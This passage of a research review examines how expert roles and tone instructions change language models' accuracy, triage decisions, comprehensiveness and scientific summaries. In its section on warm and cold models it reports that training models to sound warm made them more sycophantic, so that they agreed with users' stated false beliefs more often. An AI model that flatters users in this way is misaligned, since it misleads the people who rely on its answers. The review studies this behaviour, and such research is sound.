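These changes are uncertain because each category has only ten questions. They also vary by model. Mistral-7B's scores fell in all eight categories with expert roles, and its average fell from 8.74 to 7.16. One question was how likely two dice are to total at least 3. The answer is 35/36, because only a double one totals less than 3. Mistral answered correctly without a role, but in the mathematician role it counted nine outcomes below 3. The benefit was more reliable in safety. On one test, the longest safety monitor role raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

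### Does following instructions interfere with recall?

Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to when a model acquires each ability during training. Facts come mainly from pretraining, while later training teaches the model to follow instructions, adopt a tone, keep to a format and refuse harmful requests. A role is an instruction, so it strengthens those later behaviours. The researchers suggest that it also pushes the model into an instruction-following mode that competes with factual recall.

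Two of their results fit this account. Long roles, which contain more instruction, reduced MMLU scores more than short ones did. Llama, which they describe as highly optimised for following system messages (instructions placed before the conversation), lost 22 points, while Mistral lost 1.4.

But the researchers offer this account only as a possible explanation, and they did not look inside the models for any competition between the two processes. One of their comparisons also counts against a simple version of it. Four of the models in the table normally run with a default system message, such as one telling Qwen that it is a helpful assistant, and deleting that message lowered accuracy for all four, by between 0.4 and 4.4 points. If instructions interfered with recall, deleting the message should have helped or at least done no harm.

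An alternative explanation is that a model works best with its usual system message, and any change lowers its accuracy somewhat. Mistral, which has no default message to replace, lost the least accuracy. The subject of the role also made little difference, since every model's average score across all twelve roles was within 3 points of its score with the matched experts. Replacing the default message with irrelevant text of the same length as a role would help distinguish the two explanations.

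The two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, behaved differently on written answers. Nearly any role, whatever its subject, raised their MT-Bench scores for reasoning, coding and STEM. A matching expert role was no better than a random one and often slightly worse. Both models are small and were trained on the output of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1, mainly in these three areas. Hu and colleagues conclude that a long, structured prompt of any kind triggered the reasoning habits the models had learned.

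Both reasoning models still lost accuracy on MMLU when given a role. But they had no opportunity to reason, because the test only measured the probabilities they assigned to the four answer letters. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a role would affect a reasoning model in normal use.

### More depth and less clarity

Open questions are a better test of what users get when they ask for an expert. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,140 questions for 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question under four conditions. The first had no role, and the second had a generic one, such as "You are an expert economist". The last two used detailed roles that called for professional terminology. In one, a search picked the role whose text was most similar to the question,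 and in the other, Gemini Flash picked a role from the search's shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which condition they came from.

| Role | Accuracy | Expertise depth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 |
| Generic expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 |
| Detailed, from text search | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 |
| Detailed, from search and Gemini Flash | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 |

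The generic expert role barely changed accuracy, and the detailed roles lowered it by 0.05 to 0.07. All three roles made the answers seem more expert but less clear. These changes in depth and clarity are hard to see in the overall average because they nearly cancel out. The average is 4.390 without a role and 4.382 with the better detailed role.

The detailed roles also made answers longer. Xiao and colleagues read a selection and report that the extra text was often caveats, specialist terms, background and structured recommendations. The roles that Gemini Flash chose scored slightly higher overall than no role on requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain when climbing stairs (4.403 compared with 4.376), but lower on requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation (4.319 compared with 4.435). The overall gains were in medicine and psychology,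 but a higher quality score is not evidence of more accurate clinical advice.

This experiment comes closer than an exam to testing a professional register, because the detailed roles specified one and the model wrote full answers. Its weakness is that one small model wrote all the answers, to questions made up for the experiment. A single LLM judge then scored their accuracy without comparing them to an answer key. If the judge was biased towards formal wording, that would have favoured the expert answers, but they still did not score higher for accuracy.

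### More favourable results

Luz de Araujo and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with 21,575 questions in total. The models wrote out their answers, and a program compared these with the correct ones. Some roles, such as "expert in biology", were the same for a whole task. For others, a separate model read each question and named a suitable expertise at one of three levels of specificity, for example history, ancient history or Minoan civilization.

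Expert roles improved the score or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of role. The best result was for Llama-3.1-70B with the middle level of specialisation, which significantly raised scores on 37% of tasks and lowered them on none. The worst was for Gemma-2-27B with the narrowest experts, which lowered scores on 22% of tasks and raised them on half as many. Across all the models, the two narrower kinds of expert produced a significant average gain, but the broad and fixed experts did not.

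These percentages make expert roles sound better than they are, because they count roles with no detectable effect as successes. A role that never changed an answer would score 100%. The standard is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which was to check whether a role does what its user would want. For fixed roles such as "expert in biology", the result is much the same as Zheng and colleagues' finding of no reliable benefit.

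The gain from narrow expert roles may also come from hints in the roles themselves. A model that reads the question and answers "expert in properties of the ceiling function" has identified the relevant mathematics, and a plain note that the question is about the ceiling function might help as much. The model that wrote these roles was also larger than most of the models that received them.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested details that should make no difference, such as telling a model that its name was Gustavo or that its favourite colour was green. In the worst cases, the most harmful name or colour for a task cut accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. The typical effect was smaller, but these details also lowered scores on average. If a favourite colour can lower a mathematics score, a small loss after adding an expert role may have nothing to do with expertise.

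The most favorable recent results come from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026). They combined expert roles with an instruction to think step by step and tested this method on 20 models and seven benchmarks. They report gains of up to 44 percentage points, and the method beat the better of two baselines (a plain question and a request to think step by step) in about two-thirds of cases.

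For each model and benchmark, the researchers tried several roles in three positions in the prompt and reported only the best combination, which inflates these results. If six prompts were equally good and chance typically shifted each score by 3 points, the highest score would be nearly 4 points too high on average, which would look like a gain over a single baseline. The researchers also acknowledge that they did no significance tests.

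The other problem is that the baselines may be too low. The 44-point gain was for Gemma3-12B on the algebra problems in AQuA, where its accuracy rose from 23.2% to 67.3%. Guessing among the five options would give about 20%. Yet without a role, the same model got about 86% on another set of maths problems, so it can clearly do school mathematics. The scoring program generally took the first suitable letter in a response as the answer, and it may have misread many of the responses written without a role. If so, the role mainly made the answers easier for the program to read.

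A smaller experiment in the paper is more informative because it used roles without the step-by-step instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose for all six models, by 0.8 to 4.5 points, with an average of 2. On OpenBookQA, which tests school science, accuracy fell for four of the six. The TriviaQA result is some of the better evidence that a role can help with factual questions, but the real gain is probably smaller, because the experiment used the role and position that had already done best for each model.

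Roles can lower scores more easily than they raise them. When Khan and colleagues replaced the word "expert" with "amateur" in their best prompts, scores fell in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Some fall is expected because the prompts were selected for their high scores, but replacing "expert" with "amateur" usually lowered scores more than deleting "expert" did. This would make sense if models already answer as competently as they can by default, since a role could then make their answers worse but do little to improve them.

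### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they test different tasks. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert roles improved results or made no difference in history, but worsened them or made no difference in physics and engineering. This pattern was fairly consistent across models. The large gains in the early role-play experiments were on puzzles and arithmetic, where a prompt can help by making a model work in steps, which factual questions often don't require. Studies that average over different mixtures of tasks will therefore get different results even if all of them are correct.

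Results also vary by model, but the studies tested models in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B was insensitive to all 162 roles in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, yet it lost 3.6 to 5.3 points in the main MMLU results from Hu and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B lost 22 points in Hu and colleagues' test, but when Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested it as one of nine models, expert roles did not significantly harm its performance in at least 78% of tasks. The obvious difference between those two studies is that Llama wrote out its answers in one and only assigned probabilities to letters in the other. The questions and the wording of the roles also differed, and no one has varied these factors one at a time.

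Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that more specific roles did better, while Hu and colleagues found that longer ones did worse. Both can be true, because a specific role can be short. "Expert in Minoan civilization" names the subject of the question in a few words, while a 150-token role mostly adds praise and advice about how to behave. A user who wants to try a role on a factual question has more reason to name the exact subject than to describe the expert at length.

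### Tests on current models

Very few tests cover the models that people use now, and none of these studies includes a frontier model from 2026. The strongest model tested is GPT-4.1, from 2025. When Khan and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA, its best role scored about 1 point above the better baseline. They describe the effect of roles on models trained to reason before answering as unexplored. The nearest evidence comes from two small reasoning models that Hu and colleagues tested.

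The older results don't clearly predict how roles affect current models either. Current models reason in steps by default, which should remove one of the main ways roles used to help. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from roles written for each question, but Hu and colleagues found that models trained more heavily to obey system messages lost more accuracy on MMLU when given a role. Frontier models are larger and better at following instructions than the models in those experiments, so the first finding suggests they would gain more from roles and the second suggests they would lose more.

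## Do medical roles make clinical answers more accurate?

Clinical questions are often about what to do as well as what is true. In triage, for example, a model must decide how urgently a patient needs care. It can judge the risk correctly and still send too many or too few people to hospital, so a medical role could change its score without changing how well it recognises illness. This possibility affects how to interpret the most detailed experiment on medical roles, which found large gains for emergency patients and losses in primary care.

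### Gains on emergencies and losses in primary care

Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, gave triage cases to five models built for medicine: four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 (7 to 72 billion parameters) and MedGemma-27B. Most cases came from the records of 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke). Another 201 cases described routine complaints. For each case, the model had to recommend staying at home, routine care or emergency care.

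The prompts differed only in one sentence, which assigned the model the role of an emergency physician, an emergency nurse, a bold or cautious emergency physician, or a helpful assistant. One version left the sentence out. On the emergency cases, the physician and nurse roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points and reduced calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by about as much. In primary care, the same roles often made both accuracy and calibration worse.

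The paper's abstract describes the primary-care losses as comparable to the gains, but its results section reports an accuracy loss of about 10 points. The 20-point loss it reports for primary care is in consistency, which is how often the letter a model wrote matched the letter it gave the highest probability, and it affected only some of the smaller models. The paper charts accuracy by role without a table of exact figures, so about 10 points is the best available estimate of the accuracy loss.

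Abdullahi and colleagues also call the net improvement across all cases modest, but a 20-point gain on 1,466 cases and a 10-point loss on 201 would produce a net gain of 16 points. Either 20 points was the largest gain and the typical gain was much smaller, or the researchers weighted the two groups equally.

### Better diagnosis or more escalation?

A simple explanation is that an emergency role makes a model recommend emergency care more often. Suppose a model with no role sends 70% of emergencies and 10% of routine cases to emergency care, and with an emergency role it sends 90% and 30%. The model could produce both sets of figures from the same ranking of patients by risk if the role made it require less evidence of danger before escalating. It need not have become any better at telling the two groups apart. The table shows how many of 1,000 decisions would be right in a hospital where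 most cases are urgent and in a general practice where few are.

| | Hospital (900 emergencies, 100 routine) | Practice (100 emergencies, 900 routine) |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 630 + 90 = 720 (72%) | 70 + 810 = 880 (88%) |
| Emergency role | 810 + 70 = 880 (88%) | 90 + 630 = 720 (72%) |

The role raises accuracy by 16 points in the hospital and lowers it by 16 in the practice, although it doesn't change the model's medical knowledge. Calibration changes for the same reason. If the model always reports 90% confidence, the role reduces its calibration error from 18 points to 2 in the hospital and increases it from 2 to 18 in the practice.

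The paper's figures on escalation fit this explanation fairly well. Medical roles raised the share of all cases that a model sent to emergency care by up to 21 points, compared with 20 points in the invented hospital. Across 1,667 cases, 21 points is about 350 extra emergency recommendations. A 20-point gain in accuracy on the stroke cases requires only 293 more right answers, so extra escalation could account for the whole gain. But the 21-point rise was in HuatuoGPT-7B, and a different model may have had the largest gain in accuracy.

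Abdullahi and colleagues also divided the number of over-triage errors (treating a low-risk case as urgent) by the number of under-triage errors (treating a high-risk case as less urgent). Medical roles raised this ratio by up to 0.76. In the invented hospital, it rises from 10/270, or 0.04, to 30/90, or 0.33. More escalation would raise the ratio, but so would better diagnosis, if it prevented missed emergencies without changing the number of false alarms. The losses in primary care are the main reason to doubt that diagnosis improved, since a model that got better at recognising emergencies should not do worse on routine cases.

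On the stroke cases, HuatuoGPT-72B made roughly 100 under-triage errors for every over-triage error, even in the emergency physician role. Almost any instruction that increased escalation would therefore have improved its score.

Describing the physician as bold or cautious did not reliably control a model's decisions. If a model treated these descriptions as instructions about risk, it should escalate more often as a cautious physician than as a bold one. HuatuoGPT-72B sent 72% of cases to emergency care as a cautious physician and 69% as a bold one, but MedGemma sent 85% as a cautious physician and 87% as a bold one. Both differences are small.

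### Separating risk estimates from decisions

Tests of newer general models indirectly support the escalation explanation. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, on triage cases based on physicians' descriptions. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation, so they could tell whether a bad recommendation came from a bad estimate of risk or from a poor choice about when to act on it.

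The main test had 576 cases, including 64 emergencies. The models' probabilities separated emergencies from other cases very well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, but their decisions varied more. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly powered by GPT-5-mini, caught only 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to emergency care. The other models that Yamin and colleagues compared with it caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies but also sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to emergency care.

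The researchers then told the models how serious each error was. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a model should recommend emergency care whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Most models escalated more often when the prompt gave missed emergencies more weight, although some small models without reasoning barely changed their recommendations. With a ratio of five or ten to one, GPT-5-mini caught about 50% more emergencies than ChatGPT Health had, without making more unnecessary referrals. Since false alarms did not rise, a lower threshold can't be the only reason for the improvement. GPT-5-mini's risk estimates would also have supported better decisions than ChatGPT Health made.

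Yamin and colleagues varied the stated costs and did not test roles, but their results show that an instruction containing no medical information can greatly change triage decisions. The escalation explanation requires an emergency role to have the same effect. Asking a model for both probabilities and decisions, with and without a role, would test the explanation directly.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the change is desirable, because it counts both kinds of error equally. In the invented practice, the emergency role prevents 20 missed emergencies and adds 180 unnecessary referrals. Accuracy falls by 16 points, but the role reduces total harm if a missed emergency is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

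### How judges and clinicians rated the answers

The models answered the triage task with a letter, so their accuracy scores on it are weak evidence about clinical prose. Abdullahi and colleagues also had the models write answers in their own words to 466 patient questions designed to elicit unsafe responses, such as harmful advice or overconfident diagnoses. They added to the prompts that the patient had no access to proper medical care and that a friend had said the idea was fine.

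Three LLM judges then ranked the anonymised answers from different roles. One was GPT-5, and the other two were the largest HuatuoGPT models, which were also among the models tested. On average, the judges ranked answers from medical roles as safer, more helpful and more factually accurate. They also preferred the medical roles' explanations of triage decisions in emergencies, but this preference weakened or disappeared in primary care.

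The judges agreed on individual cases little more than chance would predict, with a kappa between 0 and 0.1. There were also exceptions to the averages. On health misinformation, for example, the judges ranked HuatuoGPT-72B slightly safer with no role than as an emergency physician. The judges were told not to use or infer the correct answer, so their rankings show which answers looked better to them and can't confirm that the medical roles were more accurate.

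Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, rated some of the same outputs without knowing which role had produced them. Two had more than ten years of experience and one had recently graduated. For each of the two tasks, they compared 50 pairs of answers, one from a medical role and one from a non-medical role, and stated their confidence in each choice.

| Clinicians' confidence | Chose the medical role for safety | Chose the medical role for reasoning |
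|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 77.5% | 59.2% |
| At least 70% | 83.0% | 65.5% |

The clinicians agreed moderately about safety (average kappa 0.43), but this figure is based on only 16 responses. The researchers could not calculate agreement about reasoning because 95.9% of responses had low confidence. That percentage probably counts pairs about which at least one clinician was unsure. If it counted individual judgments, only about six of the 149 would remain, and no split of six judgments gives 59.2%.

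The way Abdullahi and colleagues selected the pairs casts doubt on their conclusion that the clinicians' choices validate the LLM judges on safety. They used only pairs where all three judges agreed. For each task, the judges had preferred the medical role in 25 pairs and the non-medical role in the other 25, so clinicians who always agreed with the judges would have chosen the medical role half the time. The actual clinicians chose it in 77.5% of their more confident judgments, so either they often disagreed with the judges or they were confident mainly about the pairs where the judges had preferred the medical role. The ratings are some evidence that clinicians find answers from medical roles safer, but the sample is small and unrepresentative.

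### Small models in the physician role

A physician role did badly in a test of much smaller models. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 200 questions from each of three medical datasets. The models answered each question under five versions of the instructions, one of which told the model that it was a physician taking a licensing exam. Hariprasad reports that this version consistently reduced accuracy, although the paper's detailed scores show that it was not always the worst for Llama 3.2. Accuracy fell most for Phi-3 Mini on MedQA, the dataset of exam questions, from 48.0% with minimal instructions to 26.5% with the physician role.

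Guessing among MedQA's four options would give 25%, so the role seems to have removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing. One sentence is unlikely to have made so much knowledge unavailable, and the scoring method may explain the drop instead. Hariprasad cut off every reply after 10 tokens, and a program took the first standalone A, B, C or D as the answer. The minimal prompt told the model to state only the letter. The physician prompt ended with "Your answer (A, B, C, or D):", which leaves more room for an introduction before the answer.

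For example, when asked which of four blood vessels contains the least oxygen, Phi-3 Mini answered "B" to the minimal prompt. In the physician role, it began "The correct answer is A: Inferior v" before the output limit cut it off. A slightly longer introduction would have left no room for the answer letter. A reply that began with the word "A" might have been scored as option A.

The program found no answer in 105 (10.5%) of Phi-3 Mini's 1,000 MedQA replies, and the paper doesn't break these failures down by prompt. The model got 96 questions right with the minimal prompt and 53 in the physician role, 43 fewer. The failures could explain that whole drop if most of them occurred in the physician role, but almost none of it if they were spread evenly across the five prompts, at about 21 each.

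Some of the loss probably came from wrong choices. In the blood vessel example, the program read the physician's answer, A, without difficulty, but the correct answer was B, the coronary sinus. The model also chose A with the dataset's ordinary instructions, which contained no role, but it chose B when the prompt began "You are a medical expert". Hariprasad labels the medical expert prompt "formal", so the experiment compared two medical roles and never tested a formal tone on its own.

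Results from two other models in the experiment show that a score can understate or overstate a model's knowledge. Meditron-7B had extra training on medical texts but none in following instructions, and 99% of its replies to one dataset contained no valid answer. Gemma 2 followed the format well but gave the same wrong answer to all five prompts, including the two with medical roles, on 77 of the 200 MedQA questions.

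Hariprasad recommends avoiding role prompts in healthcare applications. The evidence better supports the weaker claim in the abstract of the version for a medical journal, that role prompts "may reduce reliability" (Hariprasad, 2026, *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Clinical Question Answering*).

### Larger general models

Results from these small models may not apply to larger ones, which have far less room to improve on the same questions. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.84% on MedQA, so a role could add at most about 4 points. Tests of roles on larger models need harder questions or different tasks.

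Two sources report gains on such tasks. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* tested GPT-4 and Mixtral on epilepsy cases in four roles: AI assistant, medical assistant, neurologist and expert epileptologist. Performance rose as the role became more specialised, by 13.68% for GPT-4 and 4.47% for Mixtral. Confidence also rose, by 9% for GPT-4 and 8% for Mixtral, so Mixtral's confidence grew more than its performance. As with the narrow expert roles on general knowledge tests, some of the gain may come from naming the subject, since "epileptologist" points the model towards a particular set of diagnoses.

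The second result is about whether dental patients need antibiotics to prevent a heart infection. A brief expert role raised the average accuracy of seven frontier models on this question from 83.6% to 90.0%, according to the systematic review *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*. Prescribing these antibiotics, like triage, is a decision about when to act, so the role could have changed how readily the models recommended them. The review also found that better prompts could not make up for missing clinical knowledge.

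The clearest test on a large model from 2026 found no benefit. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, gave Gemini 3.8 Flash about 400 difficult specialist medical questions from MedXpertQA. The model got 66.8% right as "a helpful assistant" and 65.2% right with a one-sentence role, such as an experienced neurologist. The difference is about six questions and could easily be chance. The scoring program could read the answers, so formatting doesn't explain this result, though it might explain the one for Phi-3 Mini.

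Kassis also tested full professional profiles, which are manuals, typically about 2,500 words long, on how a specialist works. These lowered accuracy on the medical questions by 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.5), although the interval included zero when calculated another way. Across all nine science and medicine tests, a profile from an unrelated field did about as well as the matching one. Kassis works for the company that makes the profiles, so a commercial interest is unlikely to explain the negative result.

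These tests of larger models do not show whether an emergency role changes how the models triage patients. Each MedXpertQA question has one right answer, and a model does not score higher by recommending emergency care more readily. A role could therefore change how many patients a model sends to hospital without changing its exam score.

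## What happens to the content when only the tone is prescribed?

An instruction such as "use a professional tone" can harm the content of an answer in three ways, even when the prompt doesn't give the model a professional role. Suppose a trial found that 10 mg of a drug a day lowered blood pressure over 12 weeks in adults under 65, and that some of them became dizzy. The answer could make a false statement, such as giving the dose as 100 mg. It could omit a finding, such as the dizziness. Or it could lose a qualification, such as by saying that the drug lowers blood pressure without mentioning the age limit or the 12 weeks.

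Each of these harms needs its own test. Checking every sentence against known facts will find false statements but not omissions, because an answer can leave out important information and still be entirely true. A grader has to compare the answer with a fuller one to find omissions, and with the original evidence to find lost qualifications. Most of the direct evidence on tone instructions concerns omissions.

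### Small restrictions on wording

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 requests, such as explaining how vaccines work, and added a restriction on wording. Six of the eight restrictions each banned one feature: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or linking words such as "however". The other two banned commas together with either colons or lists. None limited the answer's length or subject matter. GPT-4o then scored the ordinary and restricted answers from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness, with each pair shown side by side in random order.

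All seven models gave less comprehensive answers under the restrictions. The average loss ranged from 17% for Mistral-7B to 48% for Qwen2.5-7B. (The paper's headline range of 14% to 48% combines scores from two judges.) Larger models did not necessarily lose less. Llama lost 26% with 8 billion parameters and 35% with 70 billion. GPT-4o-mini, the only closed model tested, lost 31%. The experiment included no frontier model from 2026, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is unknown.

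Ten people with scientific training rated answers from three of the models without knowing which answers were restricted. They rated the restricted answers 17% to 47% lower for comprehensiveness, much as the judge did, and 6% to 22% lower for correctness. The lower correctness ratings don't necessarily mean that the restricted answers contained more false statements, because oversimplification also lowered the score.

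The researchers also had GPT-4o list the factual claims in a sample of ordinary answers and check which of them appeared in the restricted answers. On average, only 49.8% did. This probably overstates how much content was lost, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice, and the researchers don't report how many claims two ordinary answers to the same question would share. When they banned lists, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than its ordinary ones and only 3% less comprehensive, but contained just 59% of the ordinary answers' claims, so Mistral had probably replaced many of the missing claims with others.

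The grading method made a large difference. When GPT-4o-mini scored Llama-3.1-8B's answers one at a time, the restricted answers scored only 3.5% lower than the ordinary ones. When it judged them in pairs, the gap was 23.4%. A short answer can look complete when there is no fuller one to compare it with. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the separate scores also covered clarity, and GPT-4o-mini was told to use the full scale when judging pairs. Still, a judge grading answers one at a time can clearly miss omissions. Hu and colleagues graded expert-role answers that way on MT-Bench, so they may have missed some too.

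### Professional tone, hedging and plain language

Few users ban commas, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested four instructions that a company might realistically give, each separately on two models. The table shows the change in comprehensiveness compared with an ordinary answer.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| No conversational opening | −17.6% | −40.4% |
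| Hedged claims | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Plain language | −33.1% | −50.1% |

The professional-tone instruction required a "strictly professional and formal tone" and banned exclamation marks, casual language and informal expressions. It shortened answers by 17% to 34%. The judge preferred the ordinary answer in 82% of pairs for Llama and 98% for Qwen.

This instruction didn't ban conversational openings, but its other bans would discourage ones such as "Certainly!" and "Great question!". Banning only those openings did more damage, cutting Qwen's answers from 448 words to 113. One proposed explanation is that the opening may cue the detailed kind of answer the model learned to give in training. If so, some or all of the loss from a professional tone could come from losing that cue. Asking for a professional tone while supplying a fixed opening sentence would help separate the effect of the tone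 from the effect of losing the opening.

The hedging instruction told the models to use words such as "may" and "might" instead of stating facts directly. This made answers less comprehensive. It also requires hedging well-established claims, as in "DNA may carry genetic information", so a reader can't tell which claims are really uncertain.

Asking a model to hedge only where needed doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when uncertain. They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence by asking the question again several times and counting how often the new answers contradicted that sentence. Within each set of questions, average confidence was similar whichever hedge a model used. Once the researchers left out sentences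 with no hedge, the ranking of hedges by confidence also varied between subjects for most of the models examined. A reader therefore learns little from a model's choice of "perhaps" over "it is likely".

Plain language produced the largest losses, but Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call this result partly confounded because the instruction told the models to avoid technical jargon and complex sentences, so some loss of detail was intended. They argue this can't explain the whole loss, since Qwen's answers shrank by two-thirds. According to *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025), when medical texts are simplified, gains in readability also often come with inaccuracies, changes of meaning and omissions.

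A request for simpler language may also barely change the register. Kafle et al. (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs*, cite an earlier study in which answers about a respiratory condition stayed at a 12th-to-14th-grade reading level even after an explicit request to simplify.

Shortening answers can also introduce false statements. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested 17 models with neutral instructions and with instructions such as "Answer the question briefly". Asking for brevity reduced resistance to misinformation by up to 20%, and the effect was significant for 11 models. One question, based on satire, was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A good answer has to reject the premise, which is hard to do in a few words. An instruction to sound professional might carry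 the same risk if it shortens answers by a third, but this experiment varied only brevity.

### Answering first and rewriting afterwards

A user can separate the content from the style by asking for an ordinary answer first and then asking the model to rewrite it. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested this on ten requests with two of the restrictions, the bans on commas and on the word "the". The table shows the length of the restricted answers as a share of the ordinary ones.

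| Model | Restriction in the original request | Restriction applied in a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |

Qwen's ordinary explanation of vaccines, for instance, had 402 words. When the request banned "the", Qwen wrote one 55-word paragraph. When it rewrote its ordinary answer without "the", the result had 323 words and kept all seven steps. The models could evidently write full answers under these restrictions, so missing knowledge didn't cause the short ones.

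The recovery rates measure length, though, and the researchers didn't check how many claims the rewrites kept. They also told the models to keep the rewrite comprehensive, which the one-step request didn't do. Adding that instruction to the one-step request might have recovered some of the length without a second step.

No one has reported recovery rates for a professional tone, but the same method should work at least as well for it, because a formal rewrite can keep commas and lists. Rewriting can also change the claims, as Mishra and colleagues found when Claude corrected medical errors. A model that corrects wrong claims might also change correct ones, so a user should check important details, such as drug doses, against the original.

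Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues attribute the short answers to instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They repeated the experiment on base models, which are the same models without that training. Comprehensiveness fell by 8% for Llama and 11% for Mistral and rose by 7% for Qwen. They suggest that instruction tuning teaches a model a few templates for detailed answers, and that when a restriction blocks part of a template, the model gives a brief reply instead.

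The comparison supports this account much better for Qwen, which lost 48% after instruction tuning, than for Mistral, which lost 17%. The base models' scores also had less room to fall, since their ordinary answers scored about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the assistants.

The researchers also found that linear probes on the model's activations could predict an answer's length before the model generated any of it. They take this as evidence that the model had already planned a short reply. But their test mixed restricted and unrestricted requests, and restricted ones usually got shorter answers, so a probe that detected only the restriction would have predicted much of the difference in length.

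### Warm and cold models

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured false answers directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. They tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

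Training the models to sound warmer raised their error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. It reached 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as thinking that London is the capital of France. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. Four of the five models did about as well as before on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, so the training probably changed how the models answered more than what they knew.

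There is little sign that an impersonal style improves accuracy in general. The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on "cold" versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across the test conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy, while Llama-70B improved slightly. The cold models consistently did better than the warm ones, but mainly because warmth had reduced accuracy.

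A cold tone also differs from a professional one. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the instructions for rewriting the replies. The cold instructions were to remove "we", exclamation marks, reassurance and encouragement, which a professional editor might also remove, but not to add technical terms, passives or hedges. The warm instructions were to use contractions and a conversational style, but also to validate the user's feelings. The extra errors could come entirely from the validation rather than the informality. Training one model to be formal but sympathetic and another to be casual but blunt would separate these explanations.

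The evidence is weaker for instructions than for training. Ibrahim and colleagues put the warm instructions in the system prompts of three models and found similar losses in accuracy, though smaller and less consistent than those from training. When users stated false beliefs, the losses reached 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B. The researchers didn't try a cold system prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user asks only for an impersonal tone. In PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, Ibrahim rejects the conclusion that you should "ask your provider to make the chatbot colder".

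### Scientific summaries without the qualifications

An answer can keep an academic tone while leaving out the limits on a scientific finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading journals. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if the model described a whole category without specifying how many members the claim applied to, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

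One abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries contained one after a simple request and after a request not to introduce inaccuracies.

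| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. The researchers compare this to people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation.

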